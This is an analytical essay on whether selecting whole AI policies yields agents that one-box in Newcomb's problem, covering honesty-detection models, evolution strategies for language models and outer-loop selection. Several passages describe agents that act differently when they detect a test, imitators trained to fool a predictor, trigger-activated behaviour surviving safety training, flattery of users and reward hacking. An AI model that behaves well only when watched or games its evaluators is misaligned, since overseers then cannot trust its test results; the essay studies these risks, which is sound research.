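10[wp + (1 − w)z] + 5(1 − p) = 5 + (10w − 5)p + 10(1 − w)z

Selection raises z whenever w is below 1, but it raises p only if w is above one half. Selection with a predictor that relies mostly on claims therefore produces programs that claim to one-box but don't.

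Even if d starts high, it may not stay high. Suppose a developer starts with 900 one-boxers and 100 imitators. The predictor catches 99 of the imitators nine times out of ten, so they average 6 and soon die out. The other imitator has a quirk that lets it escape detection seven times out of ten, so it averages 12. If candidates leave copies in proportion to their scores, its descendants outnumber the one-boxers after 38 generations. The only imitators left are then ones the predictor usually misses, even though it has not become worse at catching the other kind.

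A larger prize helps here too. With the usual sums, the same quirk would bring the imitator only $701,000. Even an imitator that always escaped detection would earn just 0.1% more than a one-boxer, and its descendants would need about 6,800 generations to catch up. A developer could also keep retraining the predictor on the latest imitators, although selection would then favor imitators that the new version fails to detect.

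### Honest people and the cost of checking them

Economists have studied the same problem in connection with honesty. 鵜野 (2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of the subject, begins with Thomas Schelling's story of a kidnapper who loses his nerve. He wants to free the hostage, who promises not to go to the police, but both know that the hostage will have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the hostage to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can use it for blackmail.

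The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, proposed that feelings can bind people in a similar way. A blush may give away a lie, but someone known to blush when lying has an advantage where others need to trust them. Frank developed the idea in a 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. According to the summary in Collins (2012), *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt can stop people from cheating even when cheating would benefit them, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when doing so harms them.

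A conscience brings this advantage only if other people can recognize it, so dishonest people have a reason to imitate its signs. 鵜野 reconstructs Frank's model and adds a numerical example. Two people can work together in a way that requires no trust and earn 2 each, or they can form a partnership that depends on trust. In that partnership, two honest people earn 3 each, two cheats earn 2 each, and a cheat with an honest partner earns 4 while the partner earns 1.

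Everyone gives off a signal, such as a tone of voice. It averages 3 for honest people and 2 for dishonest people, and it varies by up to 2 in either direction. Anyone with a signal above 4 must therefore be honest, and anyone below 1 must be dishonest. People pair up with others whose signals are similar.

When honest people are very rare, they trust only signals above 4. About 14% of them have such a signal and earn 3 with one another, while everyone else earns 2. Honest people therefore average 2.14 and dishonest people 2. When nearly everyone is honest, people trust any signal above 1, and about 86% of dishonest people have one. Dishonest people then average 3.72 and honest people 3. Each type grows when it is rare, so the population ends up mixed.

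Now suppose that it costs 0.25 to examine other people's signals. An honest person with a very high signal can pay this, find an equally convincing partner and earn 2.75. Choosing a partner at random costs nothing and earns

3h + 1(1 − h) = 1 + 2h

where h is the share of honest people. When h exceeds 0.875, choosing at random pays more, so nobody examines signals. Dishonest people then earn 1 more than honest people, and their numbers grow until checking is worthwhile again. 鵜野's approximate calculations put the final share of honest people between 48% and 62.5%.

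### Inspectors and exploiters

Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt studied this cycle in a series of indirect-evolution models, the type of model that Albert and Heiner applied to Newcomb's problem. In one of them, Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, let honesty and the ability to detect it evolve together. An investor decides whether to trust a partner, and a trusted partner can reward the investor or exploit them. With suitable values for their parameters, and all payoffs multiplied by 15, the game is:

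| Decisions | Investor's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The investor does not trust | 5 | 5 |
| The investor trusts, the partner rewards | 10 | 10 |
| The investor trusts, the partner exploits | 0 | 15 |

The partner has the same payoffs as the player in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Trusting corresponds to filling the larger box, rewarding corresponds to one-boxing, and exploiting corresponds to two-boxing.

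Each person is the investor in half of their games. Some people are inspectors, who can always recognize an honest partner but pay for this ability in every game. If it costs 0.5 per game, they pay 1 for each game they play as investor. Let q be the share of honest people. After that cost, an inspector earns an average of 4 + 5q as investor. Someone who cannot inspect trusts everyone if q is above one half, which earns 10q, and otherwise trusts nobody, which earns 5. Inspectors therefore earn more only when between 20% and 80% of people are honest. Below 20%, they seldom find anyone worth trusting, and above 80%, they seldom find anyone to avoid.

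When more than half of the population is honest, an honest partner always earns 10. An exploiter earns 5 from an inspector and 15 from anyone else, so its average is again 15 − 10d, where d is now the share of investors who inspect. Exploiters therefore earn more than honest partners when fewer than half of the investors inspect.

Suppose that 90% of people are honest and 60% are inspectors. Inspection then wastes money, so inspectors become rarer. Once they make up less than half of the population, exploiters earn more than honest people and begin to spread. When the honest share drops below 80%, inspection pays again and inspectors recover. Once they exceed half, honest people again earn more than exploiters, and the cycle starts over. Güth and colleagues prove that the population keeps circling a point, in this example 80% honest people and 50% inspectors, and never settles there. In their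 earlier models, people could decide for themselves whether to buy information, and the population could settle at a stable mixture.

Less reliable inspection allows more exploiters. If inspectors judge both types correctly 90% of the time, the central point moves to 70% honest people and 59% inspectors. If they are right less than two thirds of the time, exploiters do better than honest people even when everyone inspects.

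The honest share also depends on how much inspection reduces the inspector's payoff. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short teaching summary of Frank's argument, describes a world where every cheat is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cheats would then have to deal with one another and would die out, but they can survive when inspection lowers the inspector's payoff. In the example above, raising that loss from 0.5 to 1 would lower the honest share at the central point from 80% to 60%.

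But inspection may not always cost the same. *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness* points out that people talk about whichever type is rare, which makes that type cheaper or easier to detect. A few exploiters in an honest population might therefore be easy to find, and the types would be hardest to tell apart when both are common. Sharing the cost can also help. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, see a niche for organizations that track how people behave online. One organization that examined trading programs for 100 companies could make inspection worthwhile even if nearly all the programs were honest.

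In the thought experiment, the predictor examines every agent by assumption. A real trading partner may stop examining programs after meeting thousands of one-boxers in a row. Two-boxing would then earn more, so selecting the next generation of programs on their market earnings would favor it.

### When deception can evolve

Heller and Mohlin (2019) point out in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* that results about visible dispositions can fail if imitators fake their signals. They quote Robson and Samuelson's warning that the signals also evolve: "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible."

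In Heller and Mohlin's own model, each person has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. A more sophisticated player has some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated one. If the deception works, the deceiver knows the other player's preferences and can make them believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Otherwise, both players see each other's preferences and respond to them.

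Heller and Mohlin show that, in a broad class of games, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable if and only if the gain from betraying a cooperative partner is below the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the smallest value, across all higher levels, of a level's cost divided by its chance of deceiving a player at the lowest level.

In Topper's prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting against a cooperator gains 3. If using the only available higher level lowers the payoff by 1 and deceives half the time, the average loss per successful deception is 2, which is less than the gain, so cooperation is unstable. If it deceives a quarter of the time, the average loss is 4 and cooperation can last. A developer can thus protect one-boxing by making attempts at deception lower the payoff enough, even if some succeed. In training, a limit on program size might do this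 by leaving little room for a second set of behavior to show the predictor, but it would also make it harder for the program to do its other work.

### Predictors that run the policy

These models concern people, who judge one another by outward signs such as blushes and promises. A predictor with access to a program doesn't need such signs, because it can run the program, present it with two boxes and see what it does. If the program receives the same observations in the test as in the real choice, its policy gives the same action probabilities in both, so it cannot imitate a one-boxer in the test while being more likely to two-box in the real choice.

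The program can fool this predictor only if it can tell the test from the real choice. How much this helps depends on where the telltale difference appears, as a short calculation shows. Suppose first that a share g of tests contain a mistake that reveals them as tests, such as an impossible date. A program can one-box when it notices the mistake and two-box otherwise. It passes the test with probability g and averages

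5 + 10g

It needs to recognize more than half of the tests to do better than a one-boxer.

Now suppose that the tests contain no mistakes, but that a share g of real choices contain something the predictor cannot reproduce, such as a payment signed with a bank's secret key. A program can two-box when it sees a valid signature and one-box otherwise. It passes every test, so the opaque box is always full, and it averages

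10 + 5g

This beats one-boxing for any g above zero, even with the usual amounts of money. The predictor must therefore be able to reproduce everything the program might see in a real choice, so it is not enough to make most of the tests look realistic.

A predictor that also studied the code might find the instruction to check for a signature. The instruction is easy to find in a short program, but much harder to find in a large neural network, where no single line contains it.

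Language models show that the problem is practical. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators reported that models could often tell when they were being tested, and that some behaved better when they noticed. Running a policy in a test is therefore not always enough to predict what it will do elsewhere, though these reports mostly concern safety tests and do not show how the models would behave in Newcomb's problem.

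During selection, a developer controls both the tests and the real choices and can make them identical, so no candidate can gain by telling them apart. But if candidates never see a bank's signature in training, selection puts no pressure on how they would respond to one. A program that learned to one-box without signatures might do anything when it first sees one.

### Training after selection

Most developers keep training an agent after selecting it. Per-action training against a policy-reading predictor then gradually reduces the agent's tendency to one-box, as the earlier drift calculation showed.

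The outcome is different if the agent can tell tests from real choices. Suppose it one-boxes with probability 0.99 in both, and then trains with REINFORCE on the payoffs from real choices. Tests have no payoff, so training need not change its behavior there. The predictor still sees a program that one-boxes 99% of the time, and fills the box accordingly. Two-boxing still yields 5 more in the real choice, so one-boxing declines there at the same speed as before.

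Further training has turned a genuine one-boxer into an imitator. Its average payoff rises from about 10 toward 14.9, while an agent that couldn't tell the difference would fall toward 5. A developer who watched only the returns and the test results would see nothing wrong.

Training on tasks that involve no predictor can also weaken one-boxing. Suppose a company fine-tunes its program on ordinary purchases, where taking every available discount is always best. A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so a habit of taking everything on offer can spread to Newcomb's problem. This would not happen if the program stored its response to each situation separately.

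A simple model illustrates the size of this effect. Let the log-odds of one-boxing be the sum of two parameters, one used only in Newcomb's problem and one also used for purchases. The log-odds of restraint in purchases are the sum of that shared parameter and one used only for purchases. Suppose the program starts with a 0.99 probability of restraint in both tasks, and training lowers it to 0.01 for purchases. Gradient learning changes both parameters used for purchases equally, so half of the change in log-odds carries over to Newcomb's problem. The probability of one-boxing falls from 0.99 to 0.5, although this training never included Newcomb's problem.

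Random changes can have a similar effect once selection stops. Exact copies of a program do not mutate, but companies often compress, merge or adjust the programs they copy. Suppose such changes turn 0.1% of one-boxers into two-boxers in each generation, and 0.1% of two-boxers into one-boxers. If selection continues and one-boxers leave twice as many copies, two-boxers stay at about 0.2% of the population. Without selection, the share of one-boxers drops from 100% to 91% after 100 generations and to 57% after 1,000.

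No published experiment appears to have selected agents for one-boxing against a policy-reading predictor and then trained them further. The closest evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemmas of Krueger and colleagues and the Kimi experiment, in which per-action training pushed learners toward defection. Neither experiment started with a disposition that whole-policy scoring had made as strong as possible, so an agent selected for one-boxing might keep one-boxing for longer.

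Other dispositions trained into language models have sometimes weakened and sometimes lasted under further training. Brief fine-tuning, even on harmless material, has weakened models' refusals of dangerous requests. But some behaviors that researchers trained to appear only with a trigger have survived later safety training. A habit of two-boxing only when a bank's signature is present could survive for the same reason, since training without the signature gives the program no occasion to unlearn it.

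## What selecting whole policies costs, and where developers already do it

The most obvious drawback of selecting whole policies is the computing time it takes. A candidate may take thousands of actions in an episode, but whole-policy scoring reduces them all to one total, where the few points that depend on the predictor can easily be too small to notice. Further training can also undo a one-boxing disposition, so a developer may have to repeat the selection.

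### How many episodes a comparison takes

Suppose a trading program meets Newcomb's problem once per episode and also makes 100 ordinary trades. The profit on each trade has a standard deviation of 20, so the total from all the trades has a standard deviation of 200. A one-boxer earns 5 more per episode than a two-boxer. If s is the standard deviation of the return and δ is the expected difference between two candidates, each candidate must play about

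n = 8s²/δ²

episodes before the difference is twice its standard error.

| Candidates | Other trades per episode | Episodes for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 and p = 1 | 100 | 12,800 |
| p = 0 and p = 1 | 1,000 | 128,000 |
| p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 | 100 | 320,000 |

A learner that credits single actions can look at the payoff from the boxes alone. At p = 0.5, it needs about eight trials of each choice to establish, to the same standard, that two-boxing pays 5 more. It therefore learns much faster, but the behavior it learns is two-boxing.

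The developer can reduce the noise by giving every candidate the same trades, as with the shared houses in XOR blackmail, but this works well only if the candidates trade alike. The developer can also score each candidate only on what it gets from the boxes, but must then know in advance which rewards the predictor affects. Those rewards are easy to identify with two boxes but hard to identify with a car whose reputation influences every trip.

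The number of parameters adds to the cost, because one total has to guide changes to all of them. If the return varies in a straight line with the parameters, the squared error of an evolution strategy's estimated gradient is roughly

d(s²/σ² + |g|²)/n

where d is the number of parameters, n the number of candidates, σ the size of the perturbations and g the true gradient. Twice as many parameters therefore require twice as many candidates for the same accuracy.

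Longer episodes make returns noisier for every method, but Salimans and colleagues point out that they add further variance to policy gradients. REINFORCE adds up one term for each action, so the variance of its estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps. An evolution strategy perturbs the parameters once per episode, so it avoids this extra variance. Programmers often discount later rewards to make policy gradients less noisy, but this biases the estimate if actions have lasting effects.

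The predictor must also examine every candidate. This takes the least compute if the predictor shows a copy of the candidate the same two boxes and fills the opaque one if the copy one-boxes. The copy one-boxes with probability p, so this is a policy-reading predictor, and it adds only one run per round. A predictor that runs the candidate ten times makes each round take eleven times as much compute. If a real trading partner needs a day to study a program, the developer cannot involve that partner in a search through thousands of candidates. The search has to use a simulated predictor, and the real one may respond differently.

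### Evolution strategies for large language models

For years, most researchers assumed that evolution strategies could not handle the billions of parameters in a language model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every parameter in models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 candidates per update. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

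Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In most cases, the evolution strategy matched the other methods with less than a fifth as many evaluations.

The formula above suggests that thirty candidates are far too few, but it counts errors in every direction equally. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward when developers fine-tune language models, so errors in the other directions may do little harm. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a related method on a 3-billion-parameter model, using between 100 and 5,000 perturbations. On a set of school mathematics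 problems, the gain was largest at 500.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, instead reduced the computing resources that large populations need by building the perturbation of each weight matrix from two thin matrices. In the simplest case, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This made training about a hundred times faster for large populations of billion-parameter models. They also trained a small language model from scratch with 1,048,576 candidates per update, which took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as ordinary gradient training.

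Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On Countdown, the smallest reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. Their models have a recurrent design that leaves more memory for running candidates in parallel, which favors the evolution strategy. The two methods performed about equally on Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition, but GRPO needed too much memory for a comparison. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, have since reduced the computation further by running one candidate per direction instead of two. With equal training time, their version did better than the original in 11 of 14 settings and was never significantly worse.

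Other researchers did not find the same advantage over reinforcement learning. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the code and population size of Qiu and colleagues on two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons. Both models were also in the original study. The larger one had these results on Countdown:

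| Experiment | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |

GRPO's accuracy differs more between the two experiments than the two methods' accuracies differ within either one. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation of GRPO, its settings or the evaluation could explain this. Evolution strategies' large advantage in the first study is therefore weak evidence that they are better in general, but both studies show that they can work at this size.

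Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged existing skills. As training on Countdown continued, accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning fell about 10% from its best level, while it stayed stable with GRPO. The evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that this movement explains the forgetting. They found that most of the parameter changes had little effect on performance, and attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set.

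Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computing on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 32 perturbations for the evolution strategy and eight responses per prompt for GRPO. GRPO gained more when the model had one attempt at a problem, and the evolution strategy gained more when the model had 16 or 32 attempts. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, report the same pattern on models with up to 32 billion parameters. They are from the laboratory that led the first study. They compared their largest models with public models trained by other groups, so the two methods may not have had equal resources in that comparison.

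None of these tasks involves a predictor. Whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct doesn't depend on the model's policy, so both methods approximate the same gradient. The experiments show what whole-policy scoring requires on large models, but not whether it would make them one-box.

The method of Qiu and colleagues might also fail to teach one-boxing in Newcomb's problem to a model that strongly prefers two-boxing. Their candidates always choose the most probable next word, so each one either always one-boxes or always two-boxes on a given prompt. Small perturbations may not change the choice of any of the 30 candidates. They would then all score 5, and the update could not favor any candidate over another.

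### Cheaper ways to measure the predictor's response

A developer who can look into the opaque box can measure the predictor's response directly instead of inferring it from total returns. Suppose a program plays 100 rounds at p = 0.2 and 100 at p = 0.8. The box will be full about 20 times in the first set and 80 times in the second, so the chance of a full box rises about as much as p does. This puts the environment term at about 10, with a standard error of about 1, however much the other profits vary. Adding it to REINFORCE's −5 gives the correct slope after 200 rounds. The performative policy gradient needs this kind of estimate.

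In *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020), Harb and colleagues train a network to predict a policy's return. The training data are other networks, each paired with the return it earned as a policy. The trained network can then predict the return of a new policy, and the gradient of that prediction with respect to the policy's parameters shows how to change them to raise the return.

If the predictor read each policy in the collection before that policy played, the recorded returns include the environment term. A policy with p = 0.2 averages 6 and one with p = 0.8 averages 9, so the network can learn the slope of +5. It can also reuse old returns for many updates, whereas a basic evolution strategy uses each return only once.

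A policy with millions of parameters is an awkward input, so Harb and colleagues use a compact encoding called a fingerprint. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (2022) builds on this by judging a policy from its actions in a few learned test situations. Three situations were enough to learn the best behavior in Swimmer, a simulated robot task, and five were enough in another called Hopper, while one is enough in Newcomb's problem.

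However, the network's predictions can be wrong for policies unlike those in its collection. Suppose the predictor fills the box only when p is at least 0.9, and no policy in the collection has a p close to that. Returns in the collection then fall as p rises, so the network's predictions would lead the developer to choose two-boxing.

Aryal and colleagues avoid trial rounds by giving their infra-Bayesian agent a model of the predictor. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis about its environment and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and judge a policy by how well it does under the worst of them.

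The agent's beliefs are a set of evaluators, each of which takes the expected return under some probability distribution, multiplies it by a scale factor and adds an offset. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent moves their contribution to the expected return into the offset instead of dropping it, which helps keep later choices consistent with the original plan. To act, the agent searches a grid of policies and picks the one whose lowest value across the evaluators is highest. It then draws an action from that policy and passes both the policy and the action to the environment, so κ is 1.

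In Newcomb's problem, the agent knew the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it never had to consider a worst case. It one-boxed when the predictor was accurate enough. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, including cases where the agent has to randomize.

Another experiment shows how much return an agent can lose by judging by the worst case. The agent chose between two slot machines, one that paid 1 with probability 0.7 and one that paid 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The table gives the results for agents that always chose the option they valued most. Regret is how far an agent fell short of the best policy for its world.

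| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Rate of catastrophes | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations, but its caution hurt its performance a good deal in safe worlds.

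The computation needed to search a grid of policies also grows quickly with the number of situations. With eleven possible values of p in each situation, an agent that faces ten kinds of situation has about 26 billion policies to compare. Aryal and colleagues tested only small problems with a single state and left larger ones to future work.

### Encounters without a predictor

One-boxing also costs money when nobody has read the policy. Suppose that a share f of encounters involve a real predictor and that the program cannot tell which ones they are. In the other encounters, the contents of the opaque box do not depend on the policy, and leaving the transparent box simply gives up 5. On average, a one-boxer earns

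10f − 5

more than a two-boxer, so one-boxing pays only if more than half of the encounters involve a predictor. At f = 0.2, it loses 3 per encounter. If the predictor reads the policy but is wrong a tenth of the time, f has to exceed 0.625. With the usual $1,000,000 and $1,000, a perfect predictor has to be present in only one encounter in a thousand.

As with Omega and No-mega, which policy gets selected depends on the mix of encounters in the scored episodes. A developer who puts a predictor in every episode will select one-boxers even if real predictors turn out to be rare.

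The program can do better if it has evidence about whether a predictor is present. Suppose f is 0.2 and a signal is right about this 90% of the time. Compared with always two-boxing, one-boxing only when the signal reports a predictor gains 5 in 18% of encounters and loses 5 in 8%, for an average gain of 0.5. This assumes that the predictor also knows which signal the program will see.

The share of real predictors can fall once one-boxers become common. A swindler can claim to have read a program, leave the opaque box empty and keep whatever the program leaves in the transparent one. If there are ten swindlers for every real predictor, a one-boxer earns a total of 10 over eleven encounters, while a two-boxer earns 55.

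### Influence over users and evaluators

Selecting on total returns can also reward influence that a developer does not want. Suppose two tutoring programs compete on students' end-of-term ratings. One teaches well and averages 7. The other teaches less but flatters its students until they expect little from a tutor, and it averages 8. Selection favors the second program, as it favors a one-boxer, because each has changed how its environment responds.

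A forecasting program can similarly raise its score by making its forecasts come true, and a program graded by a human evaluator can raise its score by learning what impresses the evaluator. In the news-recommendation experiment, selection appeared to favor some influence on users beyond what accuracy alone would produce.

More accurate selection can make a model start reward hacking sooner, which means earning a high score in ways the developer did not intend. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to tune a model against a critic, a second network that scores the model's output and keeps learning during tuning. Larger populations of candidates gave more accurate updates, so the model raised its score faster and began reward hacking sooner. The best version typically appeared at step 20 with 16 candidates, but at step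 15 with 32 or 64. The limiting factor was how well the critic resisted exploitation.

Qiu and colleagues report a more favorable result. They rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters for giving short answers. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the experimenters penalized departures from the original model strongly enough. The evolution strategy did not do this in any run, even without a penalty. They think this is because an evolution strategy scores a whole neighborhood of policies, and a policy that exploits a narrow flaw usually has neighbors that do not exploit it.

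This might protect against a trick that works only with exact parameter values. It would protect much less against flattery, because a model that flatters still does so when its parameters change slightly. The evidence also comes from one model and one simple reward, with four runs per setting.

Some researchers prefer short-sighted training for these reasons. One version is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," which *MONA* (2025) proposes as a defense against reward hacking that takes several steps. The method trains each action on the sum of two rewards:

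immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The action receives no credit for what later happens.

For example, suppose a coding program first writes tests, then writes code that must pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the reward from the second, so the program can learn to write tests that are too easy. Under MONA, the reward for the first step depends only on the overseer's judgment of the tests. The program can still learn to write tests that mislead the overseer, but *MONA* describes such single-step flaws as easier to deal with than a scheme spread over many steps.

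The method gives up some useful behavior. If a plan would work but the overseer does not see why, its early steps get little approval and the program does not learn them. In Newcomb's problem, an agent trained only on immediate rewards learns to two-box against a predictor that reads its policy. The overseer can change this by giving one-boxing more than 5 points of approval, which has the same effect as the internal bonus b. A person then decides which predictors the program should accommodate, and the program gets no credit for influencing anyone else. To do this, the overseer must know that the predictor exists and roughly how it responds.

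Measuring the contents of the box separately has a similar advantage, because a developer who adds only that term to the policy gradient rewards influence over the predictor but not over users.

An outer loop can undo either precaution. If a developer trains 20 short-sighted programs and releases the one with the highest long-run return, that choice again rewards every kind of influence. Krueger and colleagues designed their experiments to test for this risk.

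### Outer loops in current practice

Developers already select among complete models and programs, though few would describe it as choosing a decision theory. Whether this selection favors one-boxing depends on whether anything in the test responds to the candidate's policy.

| Outer loop | What competes | Does a predictor read the candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint selection | Copies of a model from different points in its training | No, if the score comes from fixed test questions |
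| Hyperparameter search | Models trained with different settings | No, if the score comes from fixed test questions |
| Evolved prompts and programs | Instructions or code that control a fixed model | Only if the test includes an agent that can inspect or run the complete program |
| Market competition | Released models and products | Probably in part, since customers and trading partners can study them |

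Sarkar and colleagues, for example, chose their best version of a 7-billion-parameter model by its score on a mathematics competition. The correct answers are the same for every model, so this did not directly select for how the model treats a predictor. It could still have done so indirectly, if the version that scored best also happened to treat predictors differently from the others.

Hyperparameter search can involve more rounds of selection. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) apply population-based training to eight language models. If a weak model is only moderately behind the best, their version keeps it and varies its settings instead of replacing it with a copy of a stronger one. On four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use, these models did better on average than eight trained independently with the same resources. The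 longest runs took 90 hours, with four GPUs per model.

The benchmarks consist of tasks such as logic puzzles, programming problems and simulated email, where results depend on what a model does and not on its policy. Adding a single Newcomb question with a predictor that reads the model's policy would hardly matter. One of the validation sets has 229 problems, so one answer changes a model's score by about 0.4 percentage points, while a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The inner training also credits sampled responses, so it would push the models toward two-boxing between tests.

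Evolved prompts avoid that pressure. Xu and colleagues list several methods that vary a model's instructions, test each version and keep the best without changing the model's weights. Other methods do the same with the code that controls an agent. These methods have no inner learner that could weaken a one-boxing disposition, and adding a sentence that tells the model to take only the opaque box would be a small change.

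A prompt is also short enough for a predictor to read, but the predictor needs the actual prompt or a way to run the complete agent. If a trading partner knows only which model a company uses, it will respond to how that model typically behaves across many prompts. Its forecast is then the same for every prompt, so κ is close to zero and the search favors an instruction to take both boxes.

Market competition is the outer loop most likely to involve real predictors. Companies keep the products that earn money and drop the others, and thousands of outsiders can test a released model before they deal with it. If a model has a reputation for keeping agreements, partners may offer it better terms, much as the predictor fills the box for a one-boxer. This favors such models more strongly if partners can tell one version from another. If they recognize only the brand, a new version that breaks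 agreements benefits from the reputation of earlier versions until partners notice the change.

Market selection is also slow and noisy. Perhaps a few dozen models compete at a time, and their revenue depends on price, speed and advertising as well as on how they treat trading partners. A company that wanted to know whether one-boxing earned more revenue could run its own trial, offering partners two versions of a model that differed only in whether they one-boxed and telling them which was which.
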